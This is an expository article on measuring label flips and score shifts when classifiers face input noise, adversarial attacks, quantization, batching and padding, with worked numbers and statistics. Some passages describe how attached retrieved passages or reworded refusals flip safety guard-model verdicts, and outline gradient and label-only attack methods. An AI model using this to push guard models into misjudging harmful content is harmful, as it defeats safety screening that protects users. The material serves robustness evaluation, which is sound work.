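# Label flips and score changes: measuring the effect of small perturbations on classifiers

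## What a classifier outputs and what counts as a small perturbation

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a guard model, which screens what goes into or comes out of a chatbot, sorts text into safe and unsafe. Most modern classifiers compute a score for each class before they return a label. A small change to the input or to the classifier itself changes these scores, usually without changing the label. Counting how many labels change can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring how far the scores move.

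### From logits to a label

A neural-network classifier that sorts news articles into sport, politics and business produces one raw score per class in its last layer. For an article about public funding for a new stadium, the scores might be 2.0 for sport, 1.5 for politics and 0.0 for business. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers and need not add up to a fixed total. The word "logit" has an older use in statistics, but in neural-network practice "logits" usually means the vector of raw scores, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

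A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

For the stadium article, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities are 0.574 for sport, 0.348 for politics and 0.078 for business. The full vector of logits or probabilities is the soft output. The hard label is the single class with the highest score (the argmax), here sport. Softmax preserves order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label.

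Calling softmax outputs "probabilities" is slightly misleading, because softmax only ensures that they are positive and sum to one. In a calibrated classifier, the scores also match observed frequencies, so 57.4% of the articles that score 0.574 for sport are about sport. Many accurate classifiers are poorly calibrated.

The hard label also needs a rule for ties. Many models now run in bf16, a 16-bit number format that forces logits onto a coarse grid, so the top two logits can be exactly equal. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) reports exact ties between the top two candidates at 0.15% to 6.21% of next-word choices, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Ties are therefore common enough to affect an experiment that looks for flip rates of about 1%.

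### Two margins

The logit margin γ is the highest logit minus the second highest, which is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the stadium article. The probability margin δ is the same difference between the probabilities, 0.574 − 0.348 = 0.226. Authors often write just "margin", and it's worth checking which one they mean, because one can change without the other.

Softmax probabilities share a denominator, which cancels when one is divided by another, so log(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂. The logit margin therefore fixes the ratio of the top two probabilities but not their difference. If the business logit rises from 0.0 to 1.5 and the other two logits stay the same, γ is still 0.5, but δ drops to 0.178 because the increase in the business probability lowers the other two.

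Adding the same constant, such as 10, to all three logits leaves the softmax output unchanged. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) uses this invariance to show that logits and log-probabilities are interchangeable inputs to softmax. Doubling the logits to 4.0, 3.0 and 0.0 does change the output. The probability of sport rises from 0.574 to 0.721, γ doubles to 1.0 and δ roughly doubles to 0.456, but the label stays the same. Temperature scaling, which improves calibration, also rescales the logits. It divides them all by one positive constant, which cannot change which class comes first.

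### What "small" means for an input

A perturbation is any change whose effect on the output we want to know. Calling it small requires a measure of its size, and the choice of measure depends on the kind of change.

In the strictest version, an adversary chooses the perturbation. The experimenter fixes a norm, which is a rule for measuring length, and a perturbation budget ε. The adversary may then pick any input within distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. This is a worst-case test, so a single input in the ball that changes the label is enough to count. Under the L∞ norm, the length of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value in an image change by up to 8 steps out of 255 at the same time. Under the L2 norm, it is the ordinary Euclidean length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rightly treats the norm and the radius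 as part of the specification of robustness, because "robust to small changes" is not well defined without both.

The bound is exact, but it only loosely matches what people would call a small change. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the norm ball as a proxy for visual similarity, and robustness inside it as a necessary condition that was never sufficient. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested an attack with the usual 8/255 budget using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The attacked images scored 0.067 on average, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy and 0.074 for a crop of two pixels. By this measure, the attack changes an image about as much as a trivial crop does, though a careful viewer can spot it on a minority of images.

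No choice of ε can include all harmless perturbations and exclude all those that change an image's true class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) takes an image of a rose hip and constructs several perturbations of identical L∞ length, only some of which change the true class. A ball large enough to contain the harmless ones also contains the others, so a classifier that kept its label throughout the ball would mislabel some of the images in it.

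To measure the average case, the experimenter draws random noise from a fixed distribution, without an adversary, and counts how often the label changes. Gaussian noise has no strict bound, so the experimenter fixes its spread instead. The lack of a bound hardly matters for images in practice, because each image receives thousands of independent draws and the overall length of the change varies little. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on pixel values from 0 to 1, to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The median L2 length of the change was 2.65 and the maximum was 2.76.

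They also applied mild fixed operations such as blurring, brightening and JPEG compression. The results show that the length of a perturbation is a poor guide to its effect, and that its direction matters at least as much. Making the CIFAR-10 images 10% brighter moved them by an average L2 distance of 19.1 and flipped 2.8% of the labels assigned by four image networks. JPEG compression at quality 75 moved them by only 9.3 but flipped 21.7%. For comparison, an attack that changes each of the 150,528 values in an image of these networks' input size by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 12.2, well below that of the brightening.

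Text has no natural norm. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence, and a complete rewording can leave its sense intact. Researchers therefore ask that the edit preserve meaning, and they don't agree on how to check that it did:

- *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) set thresholds from human judgements: a cosine similarity (1 means identical direction) of 0.9 between the vectors that represent two swapped words, and 0.98 between those of two passages.
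- *Brittlebench* (2026) ignores similarity in its definition and asks only whether the expected correct answer stays the same.
- *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such edits, relies on a language model as judge and on edit distance to make sure that the wording really moved.
- Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a small language model write paraphrases and then had the same model discard those that changed the meaning.

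The choice of what counts as a small perturbation affects what the experiment finds. Pinneri and Louizos open with two refusals that they call equivalent. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, on the unsafe side of the 0.5 threshold. But only the second refusal implies that the conversation was unsafe, so part of the drop may reflect a real difference in meaning.

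Some perturbations in this family aren't small in size. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) attached five retrieved Wikipedia passages, each at least 1,000 characters long, to a harmful query and checked whether a guard model changed its verdict. This edit counts as small only if we assume that benign passages should have no bearing on whether the query is harmful. Most people would accept that assumption, but it is a judgement about the task rather than a numerical bound ε on the size of the edit. Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for which transformations count as valid in attacks on language models generally.

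### Changes to the model itself

A perturbation can also change the model while the input stays the same. Engineers sometimes do this deliberately, usually to save memory, by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization) or deleting layers. Other changes come from the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digits, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it processes 32 inputs together than when it processes one.

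The resulting error is tiny, but it can sometimes change a model's output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small language model in a 16-bit format on the same sequences, alone and in batches of 32. The two runs differed in 62 of 32,640 next-word choices (0.19%). Running the sequences alone a second time changed none, so the differences came from batching. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and tested the effect of changing the batch size. At full 32-bit precision, the change flipped no label in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points, the largest shift they found.

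Neither the number of bits per weight nor the number of layers removed works well as a budget for compression. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 76% of its decisions when each weight matrix shared a single scale factor, and 5.5% when every group of 32 weights had its own. The same number of bits can therefore have very different effects. There is also no way to convert between bits and layers. One can measure the logit displacement Δ after compression and compare models on that, but this only measures the effect on particular inputs and sets no limit in advance.

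Padding is hard to place as a change to either the input or the model. Servers add filler to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have equal length. Some of the classifiers in the study by Kasa and colleagues number word positions from the edge of the padded block, so more filler gives every word a new position. The text is unchanged, but the network receives different numbers, and in those classifiers the label changed in about one comparison in five. Kasa and colleagues classify this as a change to the represented input, separate from rounding effects. The distinction is useful because rounding effects changed labels only where the top two classes had nearly equal scores, while padding also changed labels where the top class had a clear lead.

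### A flip is not an error

A label flip is a disagreement between two runs: the perturbed run returns a different hard label from the unperturbed one. An error is a disagreement with the truth. Counting flips takes no knowledge of the right answer, which is a large part of their appeal, and it also means that a flip on its own is neither good nor bad. Suppose a perturbation moves the stadium article from sport to politics. What that does to accuracy depends on which desk the article really belonged to:

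| True class | Before | After | Flip? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Sport | Politics | Yes | Creates an error |
| Politics | Sport | Politics | Yes | Removes an error |
| Business | Sport | Politics | Yes | Replaces one wrong label with another |
| Business | Sport | Sport | No | The error stays |

Accuracy measures only the net effect of these changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after quantization and found that accuracy usually moved by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers changed, up to 13.6%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Part of the reason is that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantization changed 13.2% of the wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam and 5.0% of the right ones.

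Flips in opposite directions often cancel out, but not always. In the experiment by She and colleagues, every query was harmful, so the correct verdict was always "unsafe". The added passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average across five guard models, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

The third row of the table complicates comparisons of published flip rates. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may not care about them. Including these changes would have raised their flip counts by 19% to 43% on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The flip rate defined here includes them. They can't occur when there are only two classes, as in a guard model.

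The last row illustrates that stability is not evidence of correctness. Kalita and Singh tested a network on retinal scans. The network kept its label under 93% of their mild operations but was right 62% of the time.

### Who reads what

The classifier gave the stadium article probabilities of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078. Suppose that two downstream components use this output. A filter sends the article to the desk that matches its hard label, and a second rule publishes the article without human review if its top probability is at least 0.8.

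One perturbation moves the logits from (2.0, 1.5, 0.0) to (1.7, 1.8, 0.0). The probabilities become 0.437, 0.483 and 0.080, so the label flips and the filter sends the article to politics. The outcome of the publishing rule doesn't change, because the highest probability was 0.574 and is now 0.483, both below 0.8. Another perturbation moves the logits to (3.5, 1.0, 0.0). The filter still chooses sport, but the probability of sport is now 0.899, so the article is published without a human reading it.

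Measurements on real models show the same split. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six of Laya's layers, 0.9% of its decisions changed on the kinds of items it was trained for. The same deletion raised its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 5.9% to 39.2%. A team whose software uses only Laya's decisions might barely notice the change on such items, while a team that uses a confidence threshold would have a broken product. The practical effect of a small perturbation therefore depends on which part of the output the next component uses and how far the perturbation moves that part.

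## Estimating the fraction of inputs whose label changes

### Two flip rates and their curves

The term "flip rate" covers two quantities that can differ enormously for the same classifier. Write f(x) for the hard label of input x. The worst-case flip rate W at budget ε is the fraction of inputs for which at least one perturbation δ within the budget changes the label:

W(ε) = fraction of inputs x such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

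The average-case flip rate A replaces "for some" with a probability. For random noise η of spread σ,

A(σ) = average over inputs x of P[f(x + η) ≠ f(x)]

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the complement of this probability, the chance that an input keeps its label. To motivate it, they compare an input where 1% of the nearby points have a different label with one where 99% do. A worst-case test scores both inputs as equally non-robust, although random noise would rarely change the first input's label and nearly always change the second's.

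W(ε) never falls as ε grows, because it is the fraction of inputs whose distance to the nearest point with a different label is at most ε. A(σ), however, can rise and then fall as σ grows. Suppose an input sits at 0 on a line, and a second class occupies only the stretch from 1 to 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves the input into that stretch 2.3% of the time. The rate rises to 16% at a standard deviation of 1.5, then drops to 4% at 10, because most draws then land more than 2 away from the input.

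Changes to the model need a slightly different definition. Kasa and colleagues fix the input and compare its label under a reference set-up with its label under a changed one, then average over the inputs that both set-ups scored. A single compressed model involves no random draw, so the rate is a plain proportion. There is also no ball of allowed models, so an experimenter can take a worst case only over a finite list of set-ups, which guarantees nothing about untested set-ups.

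### Which changes count as flips

W and A include changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left these out, partly because users may not care about them and partly because some of their tasks require free-text answers. Two models rarely give the same wrong free-text answer word for word, so almost every pair of wrong answers would have counted as a flip. The second reason doesn't apply to a classifier with a fixed list of classes.

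The flip rate depends on which changes are counted. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), a preprint from the company Level5, compares two builds of Clef, a 27-billion-parameter Cloudflare model that picks one option from a fixed set. The original and a build with weights rounded to 4 bits each answered 31,275 public test questions. The 4-bit build changed 1,000 answers, a flip rate of 3.20%. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The rate would be 2.77% under the rule of Dutta and colleagues, which leaves out the last group, and 1.39% if only new errors were counted.

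The literature on adversarial attacks mostly reports robust error, which is different again. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts. Natural error is the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the fraction that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. An input counts towards robust error if any perturbation within the budget, including none at all, gives a wrong label, so

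robust error = natural error + boundary error

They state this for two classes, but the same counting works for more. The worst-case flip rate is the boundary error plus the fraction of inputs that are wrongly classified and lie within ε of a boundary, so it lies between the boundary error and the robust error. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy on clean images and 60% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a robust error of 40%. Its boundary error is therefore 30%, and its worst-case flip rate is between 30% and 40%.

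A low flip rate is hard to interpret without a check on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues construct a line on which the true class alternates in stretches of length ε. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary can flip its label on every input, while a classifier that always answers "positive" never flips but is wrong half the time. Kasa and colleagues found a similar problem when they renumbered word positions in fifteen fine-tuned text classifiers to try to remove the effect of padding. Only one of 29,463 comparisons produced a flip, but five of the fifteen models had begun to give every input the same label. They therefore require that a fix eliminate flips while keeping predictions accurate and varied, and that a deliberately vulnerable control still flip, which confirms that the measurement could have detected a problem. In their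 main experiment, they dropped 22 of the 180 classifiers because they barely beat random guessing.

### Bounding the worst case

Nobody can try every perturbation in a norm ball, so researchers approach the worst-case flip rate from two sides. An attack searches the ball for a perturbation that changes the label. The common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss responds to each entry of the input, takes a small step in the direction that most hurts the current label, pulls the input back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the label changes, that input definitely counts as a flip. If it doesn't, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it. A certificate settles an input the other way, by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes its label. For any test set, then,

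fraction flipped by the attack ≤ W(ε) ≤ 1 − fraction certified

Suppose an attack flips the labels of 420 of 1,000 images, and a certificate proves that the labels of another 450 cannot be flipped. The other 130 are undecided, so the flip rate on this test set lies between 42% and 55%. Only a stronger attack or a tighter certificate would narrow that range, since testing more images would still leave some undecided.

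Most attack software searches for a perturbation that makes the predicted label differ from the true class, and it counts an already misclassified image as a success at distance zero. To measure flips, the experimenter has to give the software the original prediction in place of the true class.

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how this misled researchers. Some defences produced uninformative gradients, known as gradient masking, so PGD failed even though the models were still vulnerable. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, then sharply lowered the measured robustness of many models that had seemed reliable. Two of the four are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and the last, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients, so masking doesn't stop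 it. AutoAttack is still in regular use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, ran it on 1,024 validation images per model at several L∞ budgets.

AutoAttack tests one perturbation size ε at a time and doesn't show how many more label changes a better search would find. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, instead use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Each attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum. They keep the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and sort these distances to get a curve that gives a lower bound on the flip rate at every ε. They chose their sets of attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. With 12,000 forward and backward passes, the sets came at least as close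 as AutoAttack to the best curve that the full pool of attacks could find. This was true for all 13 test models under the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞.

The improvement depends on the norm. On a scale where 100 means matching the best curve found, no held-out model gained a full point under L∞, but one gained almost five under L2. For the usual L∞ test, AutoAttack was therefore already close to what a much larger pool of attacks could find. However, the scale is relative to the attacks in that pool, so even a score of 100 would leave an unknown distance to the true worst case.

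Model rankings change with the budget, which is the better reason to report whole curves. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 budget away from the standard reference value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places. A claim that one classifier has fewer label flips than another in the worst case therefore needs a stated ε, and preferably a range.

### Measuring distance from labels alone

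PGD needs gradients, which a commercial service doesn't provide. An auditor who sees only hard labels can still estimate how far an input lies from the boundary. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which attacks classifiers of tabular data, does this in two stages. The first tries random changes of growing size until one changes the label, which gives one point with the original label and one with a different label. The second repeatedly tests a point between the two and uses it to replace the endpoint with the same label. If each test halves the distance between the endpoints, ten queries reduce it by a factor of about a thousand.

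The result is a point on the boundary in an arbitrary direction from the original input, and a much nearer boundary point usually exists. Boundary Attack, one of the first methods of this kind, takes random steps along the boundary and keeps those that bring it closer to the input. HopSkipJump improves on the random steps. As *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, it samples labels around a boundary point to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then uses that direction and a binary search to move closer. A more recent family of methods treats the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and searches for the direction that minimizes it. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) belongs to this family, and much of the work it surveys is meant to reduce the number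 of queries.

All these methods return an upper bound on the distance, so they give a lower bound on W, just as gradient attacks do. The measurement takes more work when the scores are hidden, but it is still possible.

### Estimating the average case from random draws

For random noise, the experimenter draws M perturbations of an input, runs the classifier on each and computes the fraction that change the label. The number of flips for one input is binomial, so if the true flip probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/M). When p is 1%, the standard error is about one percentage point with 100 draws, as large as p itself, and about 0.1 points with 10,000 draws. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 draws per image for stable estimates with small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

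A method that needs less computation approximates the classifier near each input by a linear one. For a linear classifier with two classes, the flip probability under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is exactly Φ(−d/σ), where d is the distance to the boundary and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With more classes, one draw of noise can cross several boundaries, so the formula uses a multivariate normal distribution to count that draw only once. The approximation gets worse as the noise grows and as the boundary curves more.

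The flip rate over a whole test set needs far fewer draws per input. If input i flips with probability pᵢ, and the test set has N independent inputs with M draws each, then

variance of the estimated rate = [variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M] / N

Suppose that 2% of inputs are so close to a boundary that half of all draws flip their labels, and that the rest never flip. The average-case flip rate is then 1%. With 1,000 inputs and one draw per input, the standard error is 0.31 points. Taking 100 draws per input requires 100 times as many runs but reduces the standard error only to 0.22 points, because the estimate still depends on how many of the 1,000 inputs are close to a boundary. Using the same 100,000 runs on 100,000 different inputs reduces it to 0.03 points.

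A different rule counts an input as flipped if any of K draws changes its label. If each draw independently flips an input with probability p, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, that is 9.6% for K = 10 and 63% for K = 100, so an experimenter can raise the flip rate just by taking more draws.

Knowing K isn't enough to convert between the average-case flip rate and the any-of-K rate. Two classifiers can both have an average-case rate of 1% and still differ over ten draws. If every input has a 1% chance of flipping, the any-of-ten rate is the 9.6% above, but if 2% of inputs flip half the time and the others never do, it is 2.0%. A published any-of-K rate should therefore be accompanied by both K and the single-draw rate. When all the noise stays inside a norm ball, the any-of-K rate approaches the worst-case rate as K grows, but getting close may take an impractical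 number of draws.

### Random against worst-case perturbation: an example

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose the boundary near one such image is flat and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value flips the label in 1% of draws. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that component is normal with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. The distance d to the boundary therefore satisfies Φ(−d/σ) = 0.01, which gives d ≈ 2.33σ.

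A typical noise draw has a length close to σ√3,072, or about 55σ. An adversary who knows the right direction can flip the label with a perturbation about 24 times shorter, even though 99% of the noise draws leave the label unchanged. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in the other 3,071 directions, which don't bring the image any closer to the boundary.

For σ = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) puts the nearest flip at a distance of about 0.23 in this case, while a noisy image is about 5.5 away. The gap is even larger under the L∞ norm. If all 3,072 values matter equally to the boundary, the adversary can spread the 0.23 evenly and change each value by 0.0042, which is about one step out of 255 and roughly an eighth of the usual 8/255 budget. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps. A classifier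 can therefore keep its label on 99% of very noisy copies of an image and still fail a standard worst-case test on the same image.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the 2019 study found that most of its test points lay close to the relationship that a flat boundary predicts. The flip rate under noise can therefore give a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest flip, if any flips occur. If 10,000 draws produce none, the flip probability is below 0.037% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary would have to be at least 3.4σ away. But a thin spike of another class could be much closer, and random draws would almost always miss it. An input near such a spike has a tiny average-case flip probability but counts in full towards the worst-case rate, so random sampling cannot replace an attack.

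### Confidence intervals for a flip rate

Flip rates are often so low that the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly. For two flips in 2,400 inputs its lower end is below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p̂ from n inputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) measures how often a language model's decision flips when a name or another detail in the prompt changes, and uses the Wilson interval for the flip rate. For five flips in 2,400, the interval runs from 0.09% to 0.49%.

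The bootstrap is more flexible. Blagojevich and Sunderland drew 2,400 records with replacement from their 2,400 test records, recomputed the flip rate, repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. They used the same resampled records for every comparison, so they could also compute an interval for the difference between two flip rates. When the test records contain no flips, every resample also contains none and the interval has zero width, so in that case they used the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the flip rate p at which the probability of seeing no flips in 2,400 inputs is 2.5%. Solving (1 − p)^2400 = 0.025 gives 0.15%, so the interval still includes rates of up to 15 flips in 10,000 inputs.

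All these formulas assume independent inputs. Neighbouring words in a text were not independent in the earlier experiment on batching, so *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* resampled whole sequences or questions. Dependence can greatly increase the uncertainty. Kasa and colleagues fine-tuned the public language model GPT-2 on five datasets, from three random starting points each, and found that changing the amount of padding flipped 11,780 of 29,463 predictions, or 40.0%. If the predictions were independent, the uncertainty would be about 0.6 percentage points either way. Resampling that respects the grouping by dataset and training run gives an interval from 20.6% to 53.8%. This interval is much wider because the predictions come from only fifteen models, which differ a great deal.

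The same caution applies to their 226,104 batch-size comparisons at full precision, none of which produced a flip. If these comparisons were independent, they would put the true flip rate below 0.002%. But they reuse the same models and texts many times, so the actual upper limit is higher.

### The noise floor

When labels flip after a change to a model, some of the flips may have other causes. To check for this, Kasa and colleagues first ran identical set-ups repeatedly. The logits were bit-for-bit identical in every configuration they tried, so every later difference came from the setting they had varied. But they did not test production serving engines, which run a model for many users at once.

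Blagojevich and Sunderland object that evaluators typically run the compressed model once in one engine, run the original in another, and attribute every difference to compression. They measured each source of change separately on the same 2,400 decisions, for Clef and a related 9-billion-parameter model, Clef-flash. In the table below, a kernel is the low-level routine that carries out one kind of operation, and each quantized build is compared with the 16-bit model in the same engine.

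| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash (9B) | Flips, Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, 16-bit, llama.cpp engine | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, 16-bit, vLLM engine | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, 8-bit FP8, vLLM | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit NVFP4, vLLM | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, at 16 bits | 6 and 8 (0.25%, 0.33%) | 16 and 13 (0.67%, 0.54%) |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
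| Kernel | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| Quantization to 8 bits, Q8_0 in llama.cpp | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| Quantization to 8 bits, FP8 in vLLM | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| Quantization to 4 bits, Q4_K_M in llama.cpp | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| Quantization to 4 bits, NVFP4 in vLLM | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

The 4-bit builds flipped far more decisions than anything else tested. The effect of rounding to 8 bits is harder to distinguish from noise. Q8_0 flipped 21 decisions on Clef-flash, very probably because of the rounding, since restarting the 16-bit model in the same engine, llama.cpp, left every record identical to the last bit. Restarting the noisiest build flipped 20 decisions, but that was a different build in a different engine. The relevant noise floor is the one for the same build in the same engine, and a single noise figure for all set-ups would have wrongly suggested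 that Q8_0's flips were noise.

Blagojevich and Sunderland found less noise than they expected. They recorded five predictions before analysing the results, and two failed on Clef-flash and again on the larger model. These were that FP8 would flip no more decisions than a restart, and that changing engine would flip at least as many as 8-bit rounding.

A single restart can badly understate the floor. The third run of Clef's NVFP4 build differed from the second on 4 decisions, but the second and third runs each differed from the first on 22. The cause is unknown, though it could be that the first run compiled its program from scratch or that it processed longer files.

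A second change can reverse flips caused by the first, so subtracting the floor from the measured effect does not give the true effect of quantization. On Clef-flash, switching engines flipped 8 decisions and FP8 rounding then flipped 51, but the two changes together flipped 47. If two runs of the same build differ on r decisions, though, their flip counts against any common reference can differ by at most r. The three runs of NVFP4 differed from each other on up to 22 decisions, but they flipped 137, 139 and 137 against the original. Restarts changed which decisions flipped much more than they changed how many, so the total was more reliable than the list of affected inputs.

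These floors come from two models with the same architecture on one type of machine, and most restart figures come from a single pair of runs. The vLLM runs also kept 16 requests in progress at once, so their restart figures include some effects of batching. The 2,400 records are the first 200 from each of twelve tasks, not a random sample. On Clef-flash, the flip rates against the original were 1.3 to 1.6 times higher on these records than on the full set of 31,275 questions, and a bootstrap interval would not have shown this difference.

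### What accuracy leaves out

On the full set, the 4-bit Q4_K_M build of Clef answered six fewer questions correctly than the original, an accuracy change of −0.02 percentage points (interval −0.20 to +0.16). Between the two builds, 436 answers went from right to wrong and 430 went from wrong to right, which a buyer who saw only the accuracy change would miss. The split by direction was not a planned analysis, but it is a simple count against known answers.

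A significance test on accuracy would not have detected this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* uses McNemar's exact test to compare two versions of a model on the same items. The test counts only the items that exactly one version gets right, and checks whether they are split so unevenly between the versions that chance would rarely produce the split. A split of 436 against 430 is correctly not significant, because the test is for a net change. The result also depends on how many changes cancel out. If both directions were equally likely, a net loss of six answers would look significant when nothing else changed, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 against 0 only about 3% of the time. The same loss looks negligible when 860 other changes cancel out, because chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 436 against 430 about 87% of the time.

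Published accuracies don't determine the number of flips either. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) works out what they do determine. Let A be the number of correct answers before the change, B the number after it, and K the number correct both times. Then A − K answers go from right to wrong and B − K go from wrong to right, so the net loss is A − B and the total number of changes between right and wrong is A + B − 2K. The accuracies give A and B but only limit K to a range, from at least A + B minus the number of questions to at most the smaller of A and B. Clef answered about 26,174 of the 31,275 questions correctly before compression and six fewer afterwards. Based on these totals alone, the number of changes between right and wrong could be anything from 6 to about 10,200, and it was actually 866.

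Knowing the accuracy for each class narrows the range for K by 40% to 60% in that study's data. On its synthetic test set, the remaining range was 13.8 percentage points wide, about the same as the flip rate being estimated.

The changes in Clef almost cancelled out because similar numbers of right and wrong answers changed. The 4-bit build changed 1.7% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones, but there were about five times as many right answers. Dutta and colleagues point out that a wrong answer to a four-option question has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right if it changes to another option at random. In Clef, 76% of the wrong answers that changed became right. Some of the tasks have only two options, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it, and on the others the correct option was presumably often a close second.

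## Measuring the change in logits and probabilities

A flip rate doesn't show how far the scores moved. Researchers measure that movement in several ways, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. The stadium article can serve as an example. One perturbation moved its logits for sport, politics and business from (2.0, 1.5, 0.0) to (1.7, 1.8, 0.0), and its probabilities from (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) to (0.437, 0.483, 0.080).

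### Definitions

Here p denotes the probabilities before the perturbation, q denotes those after it, and m is the average of p and q. The logarithms are natural.

| Measure | Formula | Stadium article |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the logit displacement | √(Σ Δᵢ²) | 0.424 |
| Change in the highest probability | max q − max p | −0.091 |
| Change in the original class's probability | qₖ − pₖ, where k is the original label | −0.137 |
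| Total variation | ½ Σ abs(pᵢ − qᵢ) | 0.137 |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0.040 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) | 0.010 |
| Hellinger distance | √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) | 0.101 |

The norm of the logit displacement can be large even when the probabilities don't change. For example, adding 10 to all three logits gives a norm of 17.3. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) removes this effect by subtracting the average change from every entry of Δ. The norm also gives every class the same weight. If the classifier had a fourth class, weather, with a logit of −8 for this article, a drop to −11 would add an entry of −3 to Δ but barely affect the probabilities.

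"Change in top-class confidence" can mean the second or the third row of the table. The second row compares the highest probability before and after, whichever class it belongs to, while the third compares the probability of one class. They differ only when the label flips. Neither depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes, so both would be zero if politics and business had only swapped probabilities.

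Total variation includes those other classes. It is the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any group of classes. It doesn't depend on which classes gain, so a shift from sport to politics counts the same as an equal shift from sport to business.

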